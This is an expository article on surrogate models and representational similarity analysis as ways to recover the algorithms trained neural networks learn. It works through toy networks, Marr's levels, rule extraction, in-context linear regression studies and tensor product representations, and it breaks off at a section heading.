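# Surrogate models and representational similarity analysis as ways to find the algorithms neural networks learn

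## What it means for a network to have learned an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes down the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Researchers try to recover those steps with two families of methods. In the first, they fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network and interpret the surrogate instead of the network. In the second, they compare the pattern of similarities among the network's internal states with the pattern that a proposed procedure, or another network, would produce. The best-known method in the second family is representational similarity analysis (RSA).

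### Layers, hidden states and training

The plainest kind of network is a stack of layers, each of them a list of simple units. Every unit holds one number, its activation. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the rule that leads from one layer to the next, which in simplified notation is

h_new = f(W h_old + b)

Here h_old is the list of activations in the layer below, W is a table of connection weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a fixed function, usually nonlinear, that each unit applies to its total. The bottom layer holds the input and the top layer gives the output. The hidden state of a layer in between is its list of activations for a given input. In Yang and Wang's running example, the input is an image of a digit and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

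The weights start at random values. Each training step runs a small random batch of examples through the network, combines the gaps between the actual and target outputs into a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. In this basic set-up the loss depends only on the outputs, so the target outputs don't specify how the network should compute them.

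### Function, algorithm and representation

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces the output from the input. The expressions 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) define the same function, because they agree for every x, but read as instructions they are two different algorithms. If x is 3, the first doubles it to get 6 and then adds 2, while the second adds 1 to get 4 and then doubles, both giving 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) draws the same distinction between functions as sets of pairs and functions as rules, using x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1.

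A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can carry out either algorithm, if f simply passes its total along unchanged:

| Network | Hidden unit computes | Output unit computes | Hidden value at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-first | h = 2x + 0 | 1h + 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Add-first | h = 1x + 1 | 2h + 0 | 4 | 8 |

No test of outputs can distinguish these two networks, but their hidden states differ. This is why researchers looking for algorithms often study hidden states.

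A representation is the way a hidden state encodes an intermediate result. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of David Marr's *Vision* (1982), defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easier to spot in Arabic numerals, powers of two are easier to spot in binary, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. A network can represent a number in at least as many ways. A layer could hold the number 4 as one unit with activation 4, as four units with activation 1, or as a pattern across a hundred units, none of which means anything alone.

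Marr also pointed out that the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation, and the small networks show how closely the two can be linked. At x = 3, the hidden unit of the double-first network holds 6. A critic could argue that it holds x + 1, which is 4, in a code that writes every number n as 2n − 2. The final step, "add 2", then turns 2n − 2 into 2n, which is the doubling that the add-first algorithm requires. So a claim about which algorithm a network uses is incomplete unless it also specifies the encoding. If any encoding is allowed, the claim may have very little content.

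### Marr's levels of analysis

Marr organized these distinctions into three levels and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect a bill to meet conditions that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is representation and algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals, with the rightmost digits added first and a carry whenever the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the register. Marr's other example was a tic-tac-toe machine that two builders made out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It used a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

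Marr's scheme of levels came out of conversations with the physicist Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. Poggio (2012) recalled in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that they started from a paper on the fly's visual system that distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. Their first joint statement of the scheme, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels because it treated mechanisms and the hardware that realises them separately. Poggio later wanted to add learning and evolution above the other levels, and remarked that a machine can learn to recognise objects without anyone understanding which algorithms it uses. The same is usually true of a trained network, whose builders know the task and can print out every weight but don't know the algorithm, which is the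 middle level.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to artificial networks and gave a sample claim for each level. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. An algorithmic claim is that the model first finds the subject of the sentence, then works out whether it is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb form. An implementational claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Surrogate models and RSA are mostly of interest for what they can contribute to algorithmic claims.

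There may be no general answer to how finely one must describe an algorithm's steps. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise test captures the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm". One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another divides and keeps the remainder. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference disappears on a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) when numbers are written as tally marks, because the natural way to find a remainder there is repeated subtraction.

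Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, drops the question of sameness and asks which programs implement which algorithms. Every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the remainder version, but the reverse does not hold, because a program can find remainders without repeated subtraction. This one-way relation suits the study of networks because a researcher can show that a network follows a coarse description and leave the finer steps open, provided the description names its steps clearly enough for someone to check them.

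### Why the steps matter

A user may not care which of two procedures is running if they give the same answer to every possible input, but nobody tests every possible input. Suppose one network computes 2x + 2 and another has stored the answers for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Both score perfectly when tested on those 101 numbers, but the second has no stored answer for x = 101.

Marr observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. This applies even to the double-first and add-first procedures on a real machine. If a machine can store only numbers from −9 to 9 and x = −5, doubling first produces −10, which the machine cannot store. Adding first produces −4 and then −8, the correct answer.

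Failures of this kind can be evidence about the algorithm. Marr and Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Marr reports that measurements of human perception mostly ruled out their 1976 algorithm as the one the brain uses, and best supported their 1979 algorithm as roughly correct.

Networks allow a more direct experiment, called an intervention, in which the researcher sets part of a hidden state to a chosen value and observes how the output changes. The two small networks give the same output for every input. But if the researcher runs both on x = 3 and sets the hidden unit to 10, the double-first network outputs 12 and the add-first network outputs 20.

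Interventions also guard against the common mistake of assuming that a network uses whatever can be decoded from its hidden state. If the double-first network had a spare hidden unit that held x + 1, with an output weight of 0, researchers could decode x + 1 perfectly from the hidden state, but the network would not use it. Forcing the spare unit to 10 would not change the output. For this reason, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, follow a working rule from neuroscience. A pattern of activity counts as a representation of something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from it and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

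The expected result in that rule depends on the encoding. The critic with the code 2n − 2 would write 10 into the double-first network by setting its hidden unit to 18, and would get 20, the same output the add-first algorithm gives. Causal abstraction, a formal framework for such tests, requires the researcher to state which hidden states are proposed to correspond to which steps.

### Why reading the weights is seldom enough

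Each of the small networks has four parameters, so a reader can see the whole algorithm at a glance. This quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. A digit reader with 784 pixels of input and a single layer of 100 hidden units already has 79,510 weights and biases, and He and colleagues write of frontier systems with hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Craven and Shavlik attributed the difficulty to the way a network's concepts are stored in large sets of real-valued parameters, none of which has a symbol attached.

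Size is only part of the problem. Marr remarked that someone who probes single elements inside an ordinary computer is unlikely to discern what any given element is doing, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. A full map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, as He and colleagues note, was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Blass and colleagues write that working out the intended algorithm from a Turing machine's instructions is not easy in general and may be impossible, because the low-level details can make the algorithm unrecognisable.

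Researchers usually need a candidate algorithm, an explicit procedure that the network might be carrying out, before they can look for it. Marr held that an algorithm is easier to understand from the nature of the problem it solves than from the mechanism that embodies it. He urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons before knowing what information the system has to represent. In the add-first network, the hidden value 4 has no clear meaning until someone proposes that the network computes x + 1 as an intermediate step. A researcher can then test the proposal by predicting the hidden value for any other input and the result of any intervention. Comparing candidates can show which of them fits best, but the network may be using a procedure that nobody has proposed.

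### Where the two families of methods came from

Surrogate models grew out of attempts to extract readable rules from networks. These attempts go back at least to 1988, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviews them. Many early methods searched for rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as a learning problem, in which they gave the network new inputs, collected its outputs, and fitted rules to those. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents their next algorithm, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. They judged the tree partly by its fidelity, meaning its agreement with the network rather than with the correct answer. TREPAN treats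 the network as a black box, so it works on almost any kind of model, but the tree can describe only the function the network computes. Double-first and add-first networks would give TREPAN identical outputs to work from. Other surrogates also use hidden states, and *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) discusses work that extracted finite-state machines from networks that process sequences.

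RSA came from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but nothing determines which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron, or to which small block of tissue in a brain scan. So instead of matching individual units, they recorded how far apart each system's responses to every pair of stimuli were in a dissimilarity matrix, then compared the matrices. The idea of matching similarities among stimuli to similarities among internal states was older, as *Representational maps in the brain* recounts. An influential early application compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys as both species looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for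 Representational Similarity Analysis* how researchers test a candidate model by comparing the distance matrix it predicts with the measured one. The method transfers easily to comparing two artificial networks, which pose the same matching problem as a model and a brain. But it can miss differences between algorithms. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden unit takes the values 2, 4 and 6 in the double-first network and 2, 3 and 4 in the add-first network. Every distance in the double-first network is exactly twice the corresponding distance in the add-first network, so the two matrices correlate perfectly and RSA finds no difference between the algorithms.

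## Surrogates fitted to what a network outputs

The simplest way to fit a surrogate is to treat the network under study as a black box. The researcher picks a class of simple models, runs the network on many inputs, and searches the class for the model that best reproduces the network's outputs. Write f for the network, G for the class and x₁ to xₙ for the inputs. The search looks for the model g in G that minimises

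(1/n) · Σ d(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)) + λ · C(g)

where the sum runs over the n inputs. The function d measures how far the two outputs disagree on one input. For a classifier it can be 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, and for a network that outputs a number it is usually the squared difference. C(g) is the complexity of the surrogate, such as the number of leaves in a tree or symbols in a formula. The researcher sets λ to decide how much disagreement to accept in exchange for a simpler model. With λ at zero, a big enough tree could store every answer separately and be no easier to understand than the network.

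This formula doesn't include the correct answers, so a surrogate's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. Correcting the network's mistakes would make a surrogate more accurate but lower its fidelity. Suppose a network and a surrogate each sort 100 images into two categories, and each gets 90 right. If they make their mistakes on the same ten images, they agree on all 100 and fidelity is 100%. If they have no mistakes in common, they agree on only 80 and fidelity is 80%.

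Researchers measure fidelity on held-out inputs, those not used in the fitting, because a surrogate may have memorised the inputs it was fitted to. The score still depends on where the held-out inputs come from.

### Trees, formulas and controllers

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1995 tree-building algorithm, shows how much a surrogate can gain from new queries to the network. It grows the tree one split at a time, always splitting the leaf where it expects to gain the most fidelity. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there. Deep in the tree, few of the original examples may satisfy all the conditions along the path to a leaf, so TREPAN generates artificial inputs that do and runs the network on them. Because the estimate depends on the share of inputs that reach a leaf, TREPAN handles rare kinds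 of input last, and a small tree may describe them badly and still have high fidelity.

Surrogates can also be formulas, which researchers often search for by genetic programming. This method randomly alters and recombines a population of formulas and keeps the ones that score best. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) evolved formulas that take embeddings as inputs, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes for a text or an image. Their search penalised complex formulas. The best ones reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, of about 0.99 on handwritten digits and about 0.95 on a sentiment benchmark.

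These scores measure how accurately the formulas predict the correct labels. They are good evidence that the embeddings contain enough information for a fairly simple formula to recognise a digit. A network that classifies digits from the same embeddings could use that information differently, and a researcher would have to fit the formulas to that network's outputs to find out. The formulas are also hard to interpret because their variables are embedding coordinates, most of which have no obvious meaning.

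A finite-state controller is a natural surrogate for a network that plays games or controls machines. It has a small number of memory nodes, and at each step the current node and the latest observation determine the probabilities of the next action and node. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained networks with memory on planning problems in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They recorded the networks' observations and actions, then fitted controllers to the recordings in two ways. An older algorithm, Alergia, starts from a tree of all recorded histories and merges those whose recorded futures are statistically indistinguishable. Their own method, SIG, trains a second neural network whose memory must pass through a fixed number of nodes. Unlike some other ways of extracting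 automata, neither method uses the original network's hidden states.

The table gives results for three of their problems. Higher scores are better. Each score is an expected reward, except in the drone problem, where it is the probability of reaching the goal.

| Problem | Original network | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 (3 nodes) |
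| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 (3 nodes) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 (3 nodes) |

A three-node controller that keeps nearly all of the reward is useful in its own right because software can calculate its expected reward exactly, which is generally intractable for the network. But reward is a weak test of how closely a controller imitates the network. In the maze, controllers with three and 20 nodes earn almost the same reward, and their scores don't show whether either one chooses the same actions as the network by the same method.

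Failures can be more informative. On a harder problem, Hudák and colleagues found that the controller fell further behind as the network improved. When they let the surrogate's memory vary continuously instead of restricting it to a fixed set of nodes, the surrogate caught up with the network. So the shortfall came from the memory limit, which suggests that the network's extra reward depended on distinctions that the controller could not store.

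### Choosing inputs on which candidates disagree

In machine learning, the "Rashomon effect" means that many models can perform almost equally well on the same task while relying on different features or structures. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat it as an opportunity, because a user can choose the simplest or fairest of the good models. It is a problem for someone trying to discover a network's algorithm, because several surrogates may fit equally well and at most a few describe what the network does.

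Suppose a network labels years as leap years or ordinary years, and a researcher has two surrogates for it:

- Surrogate A labels a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4.
- Surrogate B does the same, except that it labels every year divisible by 100 as ordinary.

Over the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, A and B differ only on 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000, which is 1% of the inputs. Suppose also that the network follows the real calendar, in which 2000 was a leap year and the other three were not. A then has a fidelity of 397/400, or 99.25%, and B has 399/400, or 99.75%. If the researcher tests them on 100 of these years chosen at random, there is nearly a one in three chance that the sample contains none of the four, and then both surrogates score 100%. (A surrogate that labels every year as ordinary would have a fidelity of about 76%, so even the baseline is high.)

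Researchers can avoid this problem by first comparing the surrogates with each other, which requires no queries to the network, and then querying the network where they differ. On the four century years, A matches the network 25% of the time and B 75%. This shows that neither surrogate is right and that the network treats 2000 differently from 1900, which strongly hints at the missing rule. Testing only years from 1901 to 1999 would have revealed none of this, however much data was collected.

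### Learning from examples in a prompt

The most thorough attempts to identify an algorithm from outputs concern in-context learning. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers want to know what procedure turns the examples into a prediction.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a widely used test case. Each prompt has its own hidden list of weights w and contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d random numbers and y = w · x, the sum of the numbers in x after each is multiplied by its weight. The prompt ends with a new x, and the network has to predict its y. With d = 20, the paper reports a normalised squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The network can't have memorised the answers, because the weights are new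 in each prompt. The task is ordinary linear regression, which makes a good test because the statistically natural answers are known, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Several textbook methods can solve such a problem, and a short prompt can distinguish them. For d = 2, the prompt could contain a single example, x = (1, 1) with y = 2, followed by the query (1, 0). Infinitely many weight lists fit the example, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

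| Candidate algorithm | What it does | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Minimises squared error, and takes the smallest weights if there is a tie | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Ridge regression, strength 1 | Minimises squared error plus the squared size of the weights | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| One step of gradient descent, rate 0.1 | Starts from zero and moves once in the direction that lowers squared error fastest | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 |
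| Nearest neighbour | Copies the y of the closest example | none | 2 |

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison systematically. It measured the squared difference between the transformer's prediction and a candidate's, averaged over many random prompts and queries. In the formula at the start of this section, G was a short list of named algorithms with a few adjustable settings, and there was no penalty for complexity. The main transformer had 16 layers and trained on prompts of 40 examples, with d = 8. Its predictions were close to those of least squares at almost every prompt length, with a squared difference below 0.01, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour methods or a single pass of gradient descent.

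The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, so many weight lists fit them perfectly. The transformer's predictions matched those of the smallest such list, which is the one least squares picks. Akyürek and colleagues then added random noise to the y values. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression with a strength equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. Ridge regression with that strength also matched the transformer best at every noise level they tried.

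The best-matching algorithm also depended on the transformer's depth. One-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. The one-layer match was still poor, and was the closest only because the other candidates were worse. Akyürek and colleagues placed all these findings at Marr's computational level and said that they left the algorithmic level open.

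That caution is justified because no prompt can distinguish least squares, gradient descent and Newton's method by their final answers. Gradient descent from zero, run for long enough at a suitable learning rate, reaches exactly the same weights as least squares, even when several sets of weights fit and least squares gives the smallest. Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse, does too. The methods differ in how quickly they reach those weights.

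### Comparing the rate of progress

Fu, Chen and colleagues tried to measure that speed in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). They froze a 12-layer transformer trained with d = 20 and fitted a new output step to the hidden states of each layer. This gave one prediction per layer, which they could compare, in order, with the successive steps of an algorithm.

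Newton's method for inverting a single number s replaces the current estimate m with 2m − sm². For s = 2 and a first guess of 0.4, the next estimates are 0.48, 0.4992 and 0.49999872, which approach 1/2. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016 to about 0.0000026. Gradient descent typically cuts the error by a roughly constant factor at each step, so if its first two errors were also 0.2 and 0.04, the next two would be about 0.008 and 0.0016.

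For each layer of the transformer, Fu and colleagues looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm's errors most resembled the transformer's. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer added about three steps of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The transformer's overall similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match, differed less: 0.991 for Newton's method, 0.957 for gradient descent, and 0.806 for online gradient descent, which uses one example at a time. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence through a limited memory, was most similar to online gradient descent, at 0.954.

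They also chose data that should make the candidates easier to tell apart. The inputs had 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half, which greatly slows gradient descent. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched Newton's method at 21 steps, as it had on the easier data.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer. The evidence for Newton's method is weaker, because another fast algorithm, BFGS, also showed a linear match with the layers. Fu and colleagues claimed only that the transformer approximates some method of this fast class, and they noted that later work had found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps in k + 8 layers. That construction would allow only four steps in 12 layers, but the trained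 network matched 21, so it isn't following the construction. The fitted output steps are another weakness, since the network may not use what researchers can decode from its layers.

### Prompts from outside the training range

All of these comparisons used prompts like the ones in training. The candidate algorithms also determine what the output should be for other prompts, which allows a simple test. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all predict a weighted sum of the y values in the prompt, with weights that depend only on the x values. Multiplying every y by ten must therefore multiply the prediction by exactly ten. A network whose output doesn't scale this way isn't running any of the four exactly.

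Similar tests have produced evidence against the simple accounts. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. The transformer failed when the distribution of the y values changed, although gradient descent still worked. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure on nonlinear problems after rescaling the y values or widening the range of the x values. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025), Hill, Eyre and Creager used unfamiliar prompts to test the least-squares account specifically. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which reviews their findings, the pattern of failure was inconsistent with actually implementing least squares and more consistent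 with memorising features of the training data.

Comparing precision can also reveal differences between a network and an algorithm. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the transformers' mean squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. A graph that shows agreement to two decimal places would not show this gap.

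The failures on shifted prompts refute the claim that the transformer runs the textbook algorithm in general, but they don't show that its steps on familiar prompts differ from the textbook's. It might carry out an approximate version of least squares that works only for numbers of the size found in its training data. Similarly, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly only until the sum is too long, and most people would still say that it adds. Anyone who still wants to name the transformer's algorithm has to specify the range of inputs to which the name applies.

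Two papers from 2026 reduced the problem to fitting a straight line, with one slope and one intercept, using very small transformers. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a transformer by hand that calculates the least-squares line directly. It calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". The trained transformers didn't entirely match the hand-built one, and one training run may have produced a transformer that performs a key division differently. If so, transformers with the same design, trained on the same task, can learn different procedures.

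In the other paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a trained transformer has an average squared error of 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent at a well-chosen learning rate. But the network seems too small to run four steps, since a known construction needs a larger transformer for just two. Also, two methods with the same average error can still make different predictions.

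### Fitting a mixture of algorithms

A network may behave partly like one candidate algorithm and partly like another, so that no single candidate matches it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) allowed for this by fitting a weighted blend of candidates. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the sequences came from a fixed set of between four and 2,048 chains. They then compared the transformers' predictions with those of four algorithms.

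Two of the algorithms work from the sequence alone. Unigram inference counts how often each state has occurred and ignores the order. Bigram inference counts which states have followed the current one. The other two, unigram retrieval and bigram retrieval, use the same counts to judge which of the memorised training chains the sequence probably came from, then predict from the stored probabilities of those chains. The surrogate is

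p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the four algorithms' predictions and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The fitting procedure picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference from the transformer's predictions, separately for each stage of training.

Park and colleagues also designed inputs for which the algorithms make different predictions. Shuffling a sequence keeps its unigram counts but destroys its bigram counts, so it should hurt only a network that relies on bigram counts. To detect retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from a chain it had not been trained on and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a new set of random chains. The two tests and the fitted weights indicated the same dominant algorithm in each training condition.

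The most impressive result concerns a transformer trained on 64 chains. The fitted weights moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, then drifted towards bigram retrieval after about 1,000 training steps. Retrieval does better than inference on the training chains but worse on new ones. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only the training chains, yet the blend predicted how the network's performance on new chains would improve and then deteriorate. A surrogate that matched the network on the training chains by luck would have been unlikely to predict this.

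A drawback of the method is that the weights are free to change at every stage of training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced them with a single formula. They used just two candidates, a memorising predictor M that considers only the tasks seen in training and a generalising predictor G that considers every task the source could have produced. The share of M in the blend is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

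η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which M beats G on the training tasks. The last term, ΔK^β, is M's complexity raised to the power β minus G's complexity raised to the power β. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. When η is 0 the blend is half M and half G, and when η is 2 it is 88% M. M has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with their number. In the formula, G therefore has more weight early in training and M has more later, and the switch comes later when there are more tasks.

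The surrogate has only three free parameters, α, β and γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to a subset of the conditions in each setting. On average across many network sizes, prompt lengths and task dimensions, the surrogate explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression and agreed with 92% of their predictions on a classification task. On a task of guessing the contents of an urn from a series of draws, the rank correlation was 0.97. A surrogate with three free parameters is much less likely to fit well by chance than one with a new set of weights at every stage. But the test covered sequences from tasks seen in training, and Wurgaft and colleagues list unfamiliar tasks, where M and G differ most, as a next step.

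The blend may also shift within a single prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes transformers trained on several families of problem, such as linear and curved functions. Their outputs closely tracked those of a predictor that starts with its weight spread across the families and shifts it towards the right one as examples accumulate. A surrogate with fixed blending weights would average over this shift.

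### What the outputs leave open

Such a comparison can only identify the best of the candidates tested, and sometimes the candidates are too similar to tell apart. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) repeated the Markov chain experiment and found the same four phases from the network's predictions. But with many training chains, the network early in training resembled both unigram inference and unigram retrieval, because both then predict nearly equal probabilities for every state.

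A good fit to a weighted average of two algorithms' outputs doesn't show that the network contains those algorithms. If the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the network may run both algorithms separately and add their weighted outputs, or it may run a single computation whose results fall between theirs. A near-perfect fit does rule out a network that switches between the algorithms from prompt to prompt, because the average would then be wrong on every prompt where the two disagree.

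The hardest case is when two different mechanisms can produce the same predictions. In the transformers that Gibson and colleagues studied, bigram inference works by lookup. The first attention layer copies the preceding state to each position. The second layer finds the positions where that copied state matches the current state, and averages the states there. For memorised chains, the networks instead encode every neighbouring pair of states, average the codes over the whole sequence into one summary, and compute the prediction from that summary and the current state. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of this second mechanism and showed that, with a suitable design, it can also carry out bigram inference. If the predictions are the same, the mechanisms can be told apart only by looking inside the network, as with the double-first and add-first networks. The lookup concentrates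 attention on a few positions, while the mechanism for memorised chains spreads it across the whole sequence.

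## Replacing a network's encoder with a symbolic structure

A surrogate can imitate a network's hidden states instead of its outputs. This is easiest to test in an encoder-decoder network. The encoder turns the input, such as a list of digits, into a single hidden state, and the decoder produces the output from that hidden state alone. If the decoder can repeat the list 5, 2, 4, the hidden state must hold both the digits and their order. A researcher can propose a formula for how the hidden state represents them, calculate hidden states from the formula, and give these to the decoder to see whether it still produces the right list.

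### Items, roles and their products

One simple formula would give every digit its own vector (a list of numbers) and add the vectors up. But then 5, 2, 4 and 4, 2, 5 would have the same hidden state. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way around this, the tensor product representation. It pairs each item, or filler, with a role, which is the item's place in the structure. Roles have vectors too. The tensor product of an item vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The representation of a sequence is the sum of these tables:

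T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃ + …

Here is the calculation for 5, 2, 4 with made-up vectors of two numbers each. A semicolon separates the two rows of each table.

| Item and role | Item vector | Role vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, first | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | [1 0; 2 0] |
| 2, second | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | [0 3; 0 1] |
| 4, third | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | [0 0; 1 1] |
| Sum | | | [1 3; 3 2] |

The sequence 2, 5, 4 gives [3 1; 2 3] instead, so the sum does preserve order.

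Multiplying the table by a vector whose product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role recovers the item in that role. For the shorter sequence 5, 2, the table is [1 3; 2 1], and multiplying by (1, 0) picks out the first column, (1, 2), which is the vector for 5. With all three digits, the first column is (1, 3), the sum of the vectors for 5 and 4, because the third role overlaps with the first. In two dimensions, at most two roles can be fully separated. With the role vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the three columns would be the three item vectors. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that extraction is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

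### Fitting the formula and removing the encoder

Smolensky's proposal was about how one could design a network to store symbols. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, asked whether ordinary recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state, come to store sequences this way on their own. They trained networks to repeat sequences of one to six digits, with a hidden state of 60 numbers, and then fitted a surrogate called a tensor product decomposition network:

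h ≈ M · flatten(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …)

Here h is the encoder's final hidden state, "flatten" writes the table out as one long list, and M is a matrix that turns that list into 60 numbers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each item its role. The simplest is to count positions from the left.
2. Run the trained encoder on 40,000 sequences and record its hidden states.
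3. Give every digit and every role a random vector of 20 numbers, and use the formula to calculate a hidden state for each sequence.
4. Adjust the digit vectors, the role vectors and M to minimise the average squared difference from the recorded hidden states.
5. Remove the encoder, put the fitted formula in its place, and run the original decoder on new sequences with no further training.

Substitution accuracy is the share of new sequences for which this hybrid gives the correct output. Unlike fidelity, it depends on the correct answers, but this difference hardly matters for the main network here, which was right 99.9% of the time.

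Testing the formula with the decoder is useful because some features of a hidden state don't affect the output. In a later version of the experiment, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) fitted the formula to three types of recurrent network that copied or reversed sequences. Average substitution accuracy was 99.97%, although the formula explained only about 94% of the variance in the hidden states, so the decoders evidently made little use of the rest.

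The matrix M was not part of Smolensky's original proposal, but the method fails without it. On a network trained to reverse sequences, McCoy and colleagues never got a substitution accuracy above 0.001 without M, and got up to 0.99 with it. There is no reason to expect a network's units to line up with the cells of a particular table, and M allows for any fixed stretching, rotation or mixing of the coordinates. Allowing only linear encodings, and requiring a single M to work for every sequence, partly answers the worry that a claim about an algorithm has little content if any encoding is allowed.

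The same reversal network's sequences had up to six positions, so in theory the role vectors should need six dimensions to be independent. Consistent with this, substitution accuracy rose with each dimension added to the role vectors up to the sixth, then levelled off.

### Which roles fit which network

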